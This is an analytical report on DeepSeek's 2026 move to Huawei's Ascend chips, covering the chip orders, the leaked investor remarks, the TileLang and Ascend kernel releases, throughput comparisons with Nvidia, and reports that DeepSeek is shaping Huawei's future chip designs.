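Post-training also changes the model's parameters in smaller steps, whose size is set by the learning rate. When fine-tuning V4-Flash, the Shenzhen team used a peak learning rate about 54 times lower than DeepSeek had used in pre-training. DeepSeek had repeated loss spikes while pre-training V4, and they recurred even after it went back to an earlier copy of the model. It had to limit extreme values inside the experts and, when a spike occurred, temporarily use an older copy of the router to choose experts. The Shenzhen team started from the finished model, after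 DeepSeek had dealt with these problems.

The Shenzhen team also left reinforcement learning on Ascend for later work. This kind of post-training rewards a model's better answers. DeepSeek had used it to train more than ten specialist models, and then trained V4 to imitate them.

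## DeepSeek's plans to buy chips and design its own, July to September 2026

By the summer of 2026 V4 ran on Ascend, but DeepSeek could not get enough chips to offer V4-Pro widely. It did have money from its first sale of shares to outside investors, which closed in June and raised $7 billion, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2026). Over the next three months, news reports and a leaked transcript described plans to design a chip, buy a very large number of Huawei's chips, and use Huawei's chips to train models as well as run them. The last two plans appear to conflict.

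### An inference chip of its own

Reuters reported in July that DeepSeek was developing its own inference chip to rely less on Nvidia and Huawei. Inference is easier for a newcomer to start with than training, because it demands less of a chip's software and reliability. DeepSeek also knows which models the chip would have to run, and the hardware advice in its V4 paper already amounts to part of a specification. Huawei can't tailor a chip as closely to one developer's models, because it has other customers.

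Designing its own chip would do less to increase DeepSeek's supply. US rules make it hard for TSMC to produce advanced AI chips for a Chinese designer, so DeepSeek would probably have to use SMIC, which also makes Huawei's chips. DeepSeek would also compete with Huawei for Chinese high-bandwidth memory, unless it settled for slower memory, as Huawei apparently did with the 950PR.

DeepSeek still has reasons to take an interest in Huawei's designs while it develops its own chip. A new AI chip usually takes two years or more to go from first design to volume production, and until then DeepSeek benefits from any improvement to Ascend. Engineers who can specify an inference chip can also tell Huawei what the next Ascend needs, and DeepSeek can bargain harder if it has an alternative. But Huawei has reason to be careful about what it shows DeepSeek, which could become a competitor.

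### The leaked investor meeting

In late July a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors spread online. Yicai, a Chinese financial news service, saw minutes of the meeting. Citing them in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang reported that Liang attributed China's disadvantage to a lack of computing resources, not of talent or technology. On 25 July Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused a second funding round, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. It is probably broadly genuine, given Liang's frustration and the minutes Yicai saw, but any single number in it could be wrong.

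Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies, according to an account of the minutes in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang reportedly said those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", by which he presumably meant Nvidia's. He also reportedly said DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. If so, the size of DeepSeek's orders doesn't show how good it thinks the chips are. The same motive would help explain why DeepSeek might have its engineers work on another company's designs.

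Investors asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about anything else. Liang was cautiously optimistic but gave few specifics.

The allocation was useful even if it was not used for training. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that its paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, counting prompts and answers. It also estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if the fleet mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash. Most of DeepSeek's agent traffic already goes to V4-Flash, so the allocation could plausibly serve much of the paid demand. These figures are modelled because customers had little experience with the 950 at the time.

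### 160,000 chips for Inner Mongolia

DeepSeek planned to make its next order ten times as large. Bloomberg had reported over the summer that DeepSeek was developing a one-gigawatt data centre in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres from Beijing. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* relayed that part of it should start operating by the end of 2027, while The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* gave a date of late 2027 or early 2028.

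On 4 September Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there to run its models, according to a Ukrainian translation of the story (Сизов, 2026, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*). Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. DeepSeek did not respond to its questions, and Huawei had no immediate comment. One of the sources said DeepSeek had no current plan to use the 950DT for training, even though Huawei designed the chip partly for that purpose.

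Outlook Business noted that the chips would fill only part of the site. A cabinet of 64 chips draws about 100 kilowatts, so 160,000 chips would need 2,500 cabinets and about 250 megawatts before cooling, a quarter of the planned gigawatt.

Delivery could take more than a year, because Huawei is short of parts such as advanced memory, has other customers and wants to export a few chips. The order equals half of the roughly 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If deliveries begin late that year, the last chips might arrive around the time the first part of the site opens. By then the faster 960DT should have been on sale for several months, so DeepSeek may take some 960DTs instead. The order suggests that DeepSeek does not expect its own chip to run much of its inference before 2028.

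Bloomberg's sources expected the installation to be larger than any publicly known Ascend cluster, though that depends on how size is measured. Epoch AI counts a 950DT as about half an Nvidia H100, which makes the order equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre Huawei already runs in Hohhot, also in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in older 910B and 910C chips. The new site would therefore have about the same theoretical computing power as Hohhot, although Hohhot's chips may not work as a single cluster.

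CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, adds that DeepSeek and Huawei will jointly define the Ascend supernode to make long-text inference faster and cheaper. It appeared six weeks before The Information's report on chip design. But CBINEWS gives no source for this, and a supernode is a whole machine, so the two companies could change its network, memory or software without changing the chip. The article also reports that DeepSeek expects V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once 950 supernodes arrive in large numbers, which gives DeepSeek a commercial reason for the order besides supporting Chinese industry.

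### What the order is worth in Nvidia chips

Liang told investors that his 16,000 Huawei chips were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At four to one, the order of 160,000 chips would equal 40,000 Blackwell chips. The next table shows the result at other ratios. The ratios for computing speed and bandwidth come from the specifications of the 950DT and Nvidia's B300. The two throughput estimates are Cunningham's, for the B300 as used in Nvidia's GB300 system.

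| Basis of comparison | 950DTs per B300 | 160,000 950DTs in B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Training throughput, estimated | 8 to 10 | 16,000 to 20,000 |
| FP4 computing speed | 6.75 | 24,000 |
| FP8 computing speed | 4.5 | 36,000 |
| Inference throughput, estimated | 2.9 to 3.3 | 48,000 to 55,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 | 80,000 |

The usual conversion, by FP4 speed, probably understates the order's size for inference by more than half, because decode depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Converting by bandwidth overstates it, because this ignores prefill, and software tools that use V4 as an agent send it long prompts. Cunningham's inference estimate falls between the two, as expected for a mix of prefill and decode.

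Even that figure holds only for particular models and response speeds. Cunningham also assumes that a B300 has about twice the memory of a 950DT. That is true of the 144 GB 950DT, but the ones in Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinet have 96 GB. If DeepSeek gets those, each chip can hold fewer conversations in memory and the order is worth less.

For a site with a fixed power supply, tokens per megawatt may matter more than the number of chips. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300. That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's cabinets, which draw almost 1.6 kilowatts per chip. It takes roughly three of these chips to match one B300, and together they draw 4.7 kilowatts. An Nvidia rack of 72 chips draws around 140 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. Cunningham may have counted only the chips' own power. With the rest of the cabinet included, DeepSeek would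 probably get less than half as many tokens per megawatt as with Nvidia's hardware.

### Whether DeepSeek will train on the chips it buys

Bloomberg's 4 September report gave the impression that DeepSeek had given up on training with Huawei's current chips. On 21 September, The Information reported that Liang had told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority. He also expected Huawei to start delivering training chips to DeepSeek as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two unnamed people.

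The two reports probably concern different sites. Ulanqab is not due to open before late 2027, so training chips that arrive in the winter of 2026 would first have to go elsewhere. A training run also needs far fewer than 160,000 chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could complete a pre-training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 49 days. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 40% as many operations. At the same rate per chip, 16,000 950DTs could repeat it in about two months (six weeks to six months across Cunningham's range of assumptions). DeepSeek could therefore train models on a modest separate batch while using the Inner Mongolia chips to serve users.

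But a difference in site does not fully resolve the conflict, because Bloomberg's source ruled out training on the 950DT in general. The 950DT is also the obvious candidate for a fourth-quarter delivery, since Huawei's other training chip, the 960DT, is not due until the first quarter of 2027. Liang could have meant the 960DT only if "as early as" the fourth quarter was a best case that Huawei was likely to miss, or if DeepSeek was to get early samples.

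Timing may explain some of the difference. When Bloomberg published its story, Huawei's public schedule still put the 960 at the end of 2027, so a developer who did not want to train on the 950DT would have had to wait more than a year. On 17 September, four days before The Information's report, Huawei announced an earlier date for the 960DT. But DeepSeek may well have known of the change earlier, and Liang may have spoken to the investors before Huawei announced it.

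The word "training" also covers different jobs. Post-training involves so much inference that a data centre intended for inference can do a large part of it without anyone describing the site as a training cluster. DeepSeek may also treat small models differently from its largest. *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models*, an earlier report by Liu and Osawa in The Information, cited three people with knowledge of the effort who said DeepSeek had decided to train some smaller models on Huawei's chips while keeping Nvidia's for the most powerful ones.

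Cunningham's ratios suggest why DeepSeek would divide the work this way even if Ascend could train well enough. One B300 does the work of about three 950DTs in inference and eight to ten in training, so a company with both gets the most from them by training on Nvidia's chips and serving users on Huawei's. Liang's priority makes more sense as preparation for a time when DeepSeek can no longer get enough Nvidia chips for its next large model.

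Bloomberg's statement about training came from one person and described current plans for one chip, while The Information's two sources relayed what Liang hoped for and expected. Liang was speaking to investors who, judging by the leaked minutes, worried about this subject, so he had an incentive to sound confident. Both accounts can be accurate if DeepSeek wanted to train on Huawei's chips but had not yet settled on the 950DT for its main model. It reportedly plans to train V5 on Ascend in 2027, which would require better software as well as the chips.

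## DeepSeek's programming tools for Ascend, September 2026

DeepSeek published much of the software it needs for Ascend on 30 September 2026, nine days after the report of Liang's remarks to investors. The release is the best public evidence of joint engineering with Huawei, because anyone can inspect the code and DeepSeek itself described the collaboration. It covers software and a complete machine, but not chip design.

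### What DeepSeek released

The release has six parts, which match tools DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia's chips.

| Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|
| TileLang | A language for writing kernels, with a compiler that turns them into code for the chip |
| DeepGEMM | Matrix multiplication |
| DeepEP | Data transfers between chips |
| FlashMLA | Attention that reads only selected parts of a long text |
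| TileKernels | Smaller calculations and memory operations |
| DeepSelect | Fast selection of items from a large set |

DeepSeek wrote most of the kernels for training its V4 models in TileLang, according to the announcement reproduced in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026). It added that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend counterpart. That would remove much of the software work DeepSeek would have needed to do to train on Ascend in 2025, but DeepSeek did not report training a model on Ascend.

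DeepSeek also thanked Huawei's team for its unreserved support and said the two companies had worked together on a supernode of 128 Ascend 950 chips and optimised its computing and communication. In *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, 龙 called this one of DeepSeek's most direct public statements about the partnership. DeepSeek did not explain which company did which part of the work.

The machine is small by Huawei's standards. If Huawei builds it from its usual 64-chip cabinets, it will fill two, which is the most that copper cables can join, so it will need no optical modules. Its 128 chips together have 12 to 18 TB of memory, depending on the version of the 950DT, which is less than the roughly 26 TB needed to train V4-Pro. It therefore looks like a machine for inference, and DeepSeek has since used a 128-chip 950DT system to serve V4.1 Flash, an update of its smaller model.

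### How TileLang works

A group led from Peking University created TileLang and published it in 2025. In *TileLang*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) observe that most AI kernels follow a simple pattern. They move a block of data, called a tile, from the chip's large memory into its small, fast memory, calculate with it, and write the result back. Writing such a kernel is hard because the programmer also has to decide which of the chip's many units does what, and when.

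In TileLang, the programmer describes how tiles move and what calculations are done on them, and chooses which kind of memory each tile goes into. The compiler decides how to arrange the numbers within that memory, how to divide the work among the chip's units, and which of the chip's instructions to use. The programmer can override the compiler's choices.

The paper's main example multiplies two tables of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers. Every number in the result combines a whole row of the first table with a whole column of the second. If the chip fetched that row and column anew for each result, it would read about 2.1 billion numbers. The TileLang program instead divides the result into 64 tiles of 128 by 128, which different cores can calculate at the same time. For each tile, it does the following:

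1. It reserves space for a piece of each input table in the core's fast memory, and space for the running totals in the registers, the storage closest to the calculating units. It sets the totals to zero.
2. It copies in a piece of the first table, 128 rows by 32 columns, and the matching piece of the second, 32 rows by 128 columns.
3. It multiplies the two pieces and adds the products to the running totals.
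4. It moves on to the next 32 columns and rows, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has done this 32 times.
5. It copies the finished tile to the large memory.

Each time the core fetches a number, it uses that number 128 times, so the chip reads only about 17 million numbers in all. One more instruction tells the compiler to have the next pieces fetched while the core is multiplying the current ones, so the core rarely has to wait.

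The compiler can turn this program into different code for different chips without the programmer changing anything. For Nvidia's A100, it uses a copy instruction that runs in the background. The newer H100 has a separate copying unit, so the compiler assigns some of the program's threads (small streams of instructions that run in parallel) to operate it and leaves the arithmetic to the others.

Wang and colleagues found that TileLang's matrix multiplication was as fast as Nvidia's library on the H100 and 4% faster than AMD's on the MI300X. For the type of attention used in DeepSeek's V3, a kernel written in about 70 lines of TileLang ran at 98% of the speed of DeepSeek's hand-written one. The researchers tested only Nvidia and AMD chips, and left chips like Ascend for later work. Developers could write Ascend kernels in TileLang by late 2025, but DeepSeek's release brought the company's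 own production kernels to the Ascend 950.

### Why CUDA code does not run on Ascend

Each of the H800's 132 cores contains both matrix units and general-purpose units, and the same threads can use both. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) explain in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that the Ascend 950 instead has separate matrix cores and vector cores, which each run their own code. The matrix cores multiply matrices, and the vector cores do nearly everything else, such as converting number formats and calculating activation functions. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that each of the 28 matrix cores in the 950PR they tested works with two vector cores.

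To compute attention, for example, the chip multiplies two tables to score how relevant each earlier token is, turns the scores into weights, then multiplies the weights by another table. On an H800, the threads that hold the scores can also calculate the weights. On Ascend, a matrix core has to pass the scores to its vector cores and get the weights back. A good kernel gives the matrix core another tile to work on in the meantime, and signals the matrix and vector cores when their data is ready.

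Ascend also handles memory differently from CUDA. A CUDA program can read from anywhere in main memory, and the hardware automatically keeps recently used data close by. Programmers manage some memory by hand in fast CUDA kernels, but simple kernels work without this. In Ascend's usual programming style, the cores can calculate only with data in their own small buffers, so the program has to copy every tile in and out. If it starts a calculation before the copy has finished, it may use old data and give a wrong answer without any error message.

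CUDA code therefore refers to groups of threads, memory and instructions that Ascend either lacks or arranges differently. Replacing each CUDA command with its nearest Ascend equivalent could produce a working program, but the matrix cores would probably sit idle much of the time. Highly tuned code doesn't carry over even between generations of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM* for Nvidia requires a Hopper or Blackwell chip, Nvidia's two most recent generations when DeepSeek wrote it.

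### Sending tokens between chips

DeepEP moves data between the chips running a mixture-of-experts model. This is hard mainly because the router chooses experts separately for each token, so the amount of data each chip will receive isn't known in advance. Each chip first counts how many tokens it has to send to each of the others, so that the receivers can reserve memory. It then sends the tokens, often in FP8 to save bandwidth, and each receiver sorts them by expert so that an expert can process all its tokens together. The receivers send the results back, and the original chip puts them in order and adds up the outputs of each token's experts.

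Training and prefill move many tokens at once and need high bandwidth, while decode makes small transfers for which delay matters more. An earlier version of *DeepEP* had separate kernels for these two cases. It could also pass tokens between Nvidia's two networks, which is largely unnecessary on a Huawei supernode.

The library should also use as few of the chip's cores as possible. A more recent version of *DeepEP* for Nvidia's chips needs few or none, unlike the software DeepSeek used to train V3. The Ascend 950 has a separate communication engine that can fetch data from another chip, add it to local data and store the result without involving the cores. Earlier Ascend chips handled such transfers through a slower general-purpose processor. DeepSeek asked chipmakers for an engine like the 950's in 2024, but Shan and colleagues note that Google's and Amazon's AI chips have similar engines,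 so Huawei could have had the idea without DeepSeek.

赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that by late November, DeepEP on Ascend reached 90% to 95% of the links' physical bandwidth in groups of 8 to 32 chips. The speed may be lower in larger groups, as it was on CloudMatrix384.

### How fast the tools are

DeepSeek said in September that its tools came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests. The best figures are for FlashMLA, the attention library, which first reached 410 trillion operations a second in prefill and 360 trillion in decode on the Ascend 950. An update in November raised these to 425 and 372 trillion, or 98.5% and 86.1% of the hardware's limit, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026).

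Both percentages imply a limit of about 432 trillion operations a second, roughly the chip's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. According to 赵, FlashMLA reaches 1,350 trillion in prefill and 1,024 trillion in decode on Nvidia's B200. Those figures are 60% and 46% of the B200's 16-bit speed, but about three times the speeds on Ascend. The software on Ascend already runs close to the chip's limit, which shows that it is good but also that improving it can't add much speed.

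DeepSeek also published charts of how fast the whole model runs on both chips. A contributor to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 read the values off these charts for the site's article *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*. The next table shows decode speeds in tokens per second per chip, for conversations of about 130,000 tokens on 64 chips.

| Users per chip | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B200 | B200 ÷ 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
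| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 2.1 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 2.8 |

With few users, neither chip has enough work, and fixed delays take up much of the time. 钛媒体 explains the growing gap mainly by memory bandwidth, but the B200 has only twice the 950DT's bandwidth, which can't by itself produce a 2.8-fold gap. The gap is much closer to the 2.75-fold difference between the two decode attention kernels, which makes sense because attention takes much of the time in long conversations. In prefill, the B200 was about 2.7 times as fast at every batch size.

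On 1 December, DeepSeek released its production inference code for Ascend, along with figures from its live service. The average prompt had 98,000 tokens, half of users waited no more than 277 milliseconds for the first token, and each user then got 138 tokens a second, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). The wait is this short because the system has usually stored most of the prompt from earlier in the conversation. 钛媒体 infers from the speed that each chip serves roughly 64 users. At that load, the B200 leads by about two to one.

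The gap appears larger in the revenue figures. 赵 reports that at 80% load and off-peak prices, each Ascend chip earned 117.9 yuan an hour (about $17), compared with 318.1 yuan for an unnamed competitor that is probably the B200 or GB200. The ratio of 2.7 is fairly close to Cunningham's estimate that one B300 does the inference work of about three 950DTs. DeepSeek chose these tests and wants Chinese chips to succeed, but the results do not favor Huawei, and other developers can run the published code themselves.

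### How far this loosens CUDA's hold

The description of a kernel's tiles and calculations is the part that carries over most easily between makes of chip. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* reports that a matrix multiplication takes about 30 lines in TileLang and more than 500 in CUDA. Supporting a new make of chip mostly requires a new back end, the part of the compiler that produces code for that chip. TileLang officially supports Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Ascend 950 chips, and separate projects have adapted it to several other Chinese chips.

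雷峰网's claim that one set of code can run on every chip goes too far, at least if the code is supposed to be fast. With one tile per core, the 64 tiles in the example above would occupy only 48% of an H800's 132 cores. Splitting each tile in half would raise that to 97%, but the chip would have to read 50% more data. The 950PR that Shan and Patel tested has 28 matrix cores, so it would need three rounds to process 64 tiles, keeping the cores 76% busy. Using 128 half-size tiles would raise that only to 91%, so the extra reading is less likely to be worthwhile.

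DeepSeek keeps the Ascend versions of DeepGEMM and DeepEP in separate repositories, which suggests that they share little code with the Nvidia versions. DeepSeek also still writes some code by hand. According to 钛媒体, the decode kernel in the public FlashMLA is 5% to 10% slower than the one DeepSeek uses internally because it lacks a piece of hand-tuned machine-level code.

AMD's experience with V4 similarly suggests that TileLang may be a quick way to write a decent kernel, but not always the best way to write the fastest one. When V4 came out, AMD's MI355X generated only one or two tokens a second for each user. AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times as fast in under a month by replacing generic code with proper kernels, including TileLang kernels for attention. They later rewrote the main attention kernel in Triton, a rival language, as one of several changes that together brought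 another large gain.

雷峰网 points out that, besides kernels, training requires developers to replace NCCL, Nvidia's library for combining results across chips, with Huawei's HCCL. The two libraries differ in their commands, speed and handling of failures, and a mistake in adapting one operation could ruin a training run without producing an error message.

CANN, which all of this depends on, has improved a lot. vLLM's *Release note* says that older versions of the open-source software for running models on Ascend gave inaccurate results when V3 and R1 handled long texts. By April 2026, CANN and CUDA were the only platforms that ran V4 well on release day, according to Shan and colleagues. Even Nvidia's inference program, TensorRT-LLM, produced corrupted answers with V4-Pro for more than a week, because its engineers had removed a check that would have stopped an unsuitable kernel from running.

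Shan and Patel describe Huawei's software as already mature. That is fair for running DeepSeek's models, but Huawei gives these models the most attention, often before their release. A less prominent developer with an unusual model would probably have to write more of its own kernels. In training, the Shenzhen team got only about 12% of the 910C's theoretical speed from the public software before tuning it.

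Huawei is making this tuning easier for outsiders. In August it open-sourced part of its compiler and a version of Triton for Ascend, as described in Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*. Languages such as TileLang make it easier for developers to move from CUDA to Ascend, but also from Ascend to another Chinese chip.

### What the kernels reveal about the chip

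To bring a kernel close to a chip's performance limit, engineers have to find out what slows it down at each step. They can fix the causes that are in the software immediately. For those in the chip, a model developer that writes its own kernels can tell the chip's designer how much each one slows the kernel.

V4 stores its record of earlier tokens mostly in FP8, but the attention calculation uses 16-bit numbers. In FlashMLA's decode kernel, the vector cores therefore have to convert the stored numbers before the matrix cores can multiply them. 东方财富网 names this conversion as a likely bottleneck, along with memory bandwidth and coordination between the cores. Huawei could add vector capacity or, as DeepSeek suggested to chipmakers in 2024, convert the numbers on their way from memory. The kernel already reaches 86.1% of the limit in measurements, so removing every delay would make it at most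 16% faster.

During prefill, by contrast, the matrix cores are busy almost all the time, so only faster arithmetic would help. In a later chip, Huawei could raise the 16-bit speed that it lowered in the 950, or DeepSeek could adapt its attention to 8-bit numbers. Switching to 8-bit numbers would need no extra chip area but might make the model less accurate, and DeepSeek is better placed than Huawei to test that.

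Having the same kernels on Nvidia and Ascend chips also makes it easier to spot features that Ascend lacks. If the compiler needs several instructions on Ascend for a step that takes one on Nvidia's chips, Huawei could add an instruction for that step. Chip designers commonly run important programs on a simulated chip before manufacturing it, and DeepSeek's kernels would let them test how a proposed change affects a real model.

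Huawei can apply some of these lessons to CANN immediately, but new circuits take much longer. The design of the 960DT, due in early 2027, was almost certainly finished by the time DeepSeek published its kernels. The 970, due in 2028, is probably the first chip in which Huawei could make larger changes in response.

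## The report that DeepSeek is shaping Huawei's chips, October 2026

On 19 October 2026, less than three weeks after DeepSeek released its tools for Ascend, The Information reported that DeepSeek was also helping to shape the design of Huawei's future AI chips. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) describes the relationship as reportedly closer than the usual one between a supplier and a customer.

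### The claims and their sources

The Information's articles are paywalled, so the details spread mostly through summaries such as EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips*, published the same day. In the table, the first claim comes directly from The Information and the rest from EconoTimes.

| Claim | What else is known |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek is helping to shape future Huawei AI chips | DeepSeek has confirmed joint work on software and a supernode, but not on chips |
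| Huawei engineers work at DeepSeek's offices to improve chip designs | The Financial Times reported a similar posting in 2025, to help with training |
| The work covers AI computation, data transfer between processors and training efficiency | DeepSeek had published requests in all three areas |
| DeepSeek intends to start training on the 950DT by the end of 2026 | Liang reportedly expected training chips from the fourth quarter, but Bloomberg's source knew of no plan to train on the 950DT |
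| DeepSeek will get most of the upcoming 960DTs, with deliveries in the first quarter of 2027 | Huawei has announced the release date, but not who gets the chips |
| DeepSeek is still looking for ways to get Nvidia's advanced chips | Liang reportedly told investors something similar in July |

EconoTimes credits The Information for the account of the engineers and their three areas of work, but is less clear about its source for the last three claims. The training date and the 960DT allocation probably come from the same article, since The Information's public keywords for it include both chips. EconoTimes quotes neither company. The firmest public statement about the partnership is still DeepSeek's own from 30 September, which was about programming tools (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*, 2026).

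The Information has a good record on this subject. In early April it reported that V4 would run on Huawei's newest chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026), and Huawei announced the same thing three weeks later. This makes the main claim about chip design more credible, but the details in EconoTimes are secondhand.

Chipmakers often send engineers to help important customers with software, so the presence of Huawei engineers at DeepSeek is weak evidence by itself of work on chip design. But EconoTimes reports that the engineers are improving the designs according to DeepSeek's technical requirements. If so, Huawei would still design the chip, while DeepSeek would explain what its models need and test whether a proposed change helps. Working at DeepSeek's offices lets Huawei's engineers study unreleased models without DeepSeek having to send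 the models elsewhere.

The claim about the 960DT allocation may be the most commercially important, but it is ambiguous. "Most" could mean most of the first batch or most of all the 960DTs Huawei ever makes. The first reading is much more likely, because Huawei has many large customers. The first batch could be small. If Huawei delivered 20,000 chips in the first quarter, a bare majority would be just over 10,000, roughly the number EconoTimes gives as the minimum for training an advanced model. Getting most of the batch would still be an improvement for DeepSeek, whose reported allocation of 16,000 Ascend 950s in the summer was smaller than those of the larger internet companies.

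Later coverage supports the claim that DeepSeek wants to train on Ascend. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a report in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily on 3 November, and *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) named the 950 as the main hardware. Both reports describe plans for 2027, so they do not confirm that training would start by the end of 2026. They may also rely on some of the same sources as The Information.

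### Whether DeepSeek is a "co-designer"

Co-design means developing a chip and the models that run on it together so that they suit each other. In its headline and public summary, The Information says only that DeepSeek is "shaping" the chips. The word "co-design" appears a day later, in Hess's headline in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. Calling DeepSeek a "co-designer" goes further than either term, because it suggests that DeepSeek's engineers design circuits or that the company shares responsibility for the chip.

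In June, Shan and colleagues had already used "co-designed" in a different sense. They described V4 as partly co-designed for inference on Ascend, meaning that DeepSeek had fitted its model to Huawei's existing chip. In April, Reuters had reported similar work, in which DeepSeek spent several months with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer rewriting parts of V4's code.

China AI Dispatch's newsletter article *The Co-Design* concluded from the June analysis that the model and the chip had been "built looking at each other". The analysis doesn't support this, since a model can suit a chip very well without having influenced its design. The October report is therefore new in describing influence in the other direction, from DeepSeek to the chip.

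### What the work could involve

Nobody has published a list of the changes DeepSeek wants in the next Ascend chips, but its earlier papers and software suggest what each of the three areas might include. For computation, DeepSeek has asked for chips that multiply FP4 numbers by FP8 numbers faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers, which would suit the way V4 stores its experts.

Data transfer can also affect the order in which a chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. In the 16-bit format BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 twice to 256 still gives 256. Adding the two ones first and then 256 gives 258. If a chip adds results from other chips in whatever order they arrive, the same calculation can give different answers from one run to the next.

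Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek tried to remove all such variation to keep reinforcement learning stable. It wrote its own kernels to add numbers in a fixed order regardless of how many requests the chip handles at once, which rules out some common ways of making kernels faster. The 950's communication engine can already add up data from several chips. If a later version guaranteed a fixed order without slowing down, DeepSeek could get reproducible results with less loss of speed. A chip designer might not think of this feature without seeing how a developer trains its models.

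Training efficiency is a broader goal, and it matters more when chips are scarce. Raising the utilisation of 10,000 chips from 30% to 40% adds as much computing work as Huawei would get by making about 3,300 more chips. Some of that gain can come from software, as the Shenzhen team showed on the 910C, and the rest requires changes to the network or the chip.

### How long it takes to develop a chip

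DeepSeek's influence depends on how far along each chip is in development. The table gives rough industry norms for a large AI chip. Some stages overlap, so the whole process usually takes two to four years.

| Stage | Result | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The number and type of cores, number formats, memory and links | 6–12 months |
| Logic design and verification | A complete description of the circuits, tested in simulation | 9–18 months |
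| Physical design | The position of every transistor and wire | 6–9 months |
| First manufacture and packaging | Test chips | 3–5 months |
| Testing | A decision to start production or correct the design | 3–6 months |
| Volume production | The first large deliveries to customers | 4–6 months |

During the architecture stage, a developer can still ask for a different balance between computing speed, memory and interconnect. Engineers then write the circuits in a specialised programming language and simulate them to find errors. At this point they can still add an instruction or a number format, but changing one unit may force them to redo and retest others. In physical design, software places billions of transistors on the chip, and even a small addition may no longer fit.

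The design is final at tape-out, when the company sends it to the foundry. The foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints the circuits, and processes the first wafers over several months. Engineers then test the finished chips with real programs. If they find a serious fault, they correct the design and have the chip made again. They can sometimes repair a circuit faster by changing only the wiring, which the foundry adds after it has made the transistors, but they can rarely add a new circuit this way.

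Google's first AI chip was in use in data centres only 15 months after the project started, but it was much simpler than a modern Ascend, since it handled only inference, mostly with 8-bit whole numbers. OpenAI and the American chip company Broadcom had worked on a chip for about 18 months when they announced it in October 2025, and they planned to install the first ones in the second half of 2026. DeepSeek had worked on its own inference chip for about a year but was still at an early stage, talking to foundries and memory suppliers, according to Capacity's *China’s DeepSeek reportedly developing in-house AI chip to cut Nvidia, Huawei reliance* (2026).

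### Which Ascend chips DeepSeek can still influence

By the norms above, a chip reaches customers 10 to 17 months after tape-out, so each chip's design should be final roughly that long before the middle of the quarter in which it is due. The 950DT needs a different calculation because it has the same compute die as the 950PR, as Epoch AI notes. The Information reported that Huawei planned to start mass production of the 950PR in April 2026. That implies the die's tape-out was 6 to 11 months earlier.

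| Chip | Due | Estimated tape-out | Open to change in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | May to October 2025 | Software, firmware, choice of variants |
| 960DT | Q1 2027 | September 2025 to April 2026 | The same, and parts of the supernode |
| 960PR | Q3 2027 | March to October 2026 | The same, and possibly the memory |
| 970 | 2028 | June 2027 to January 2028, if due in Q4 | Number formats, instructions, some circuits |
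| 980 | 2029 | 2028 | Most of the architecture |

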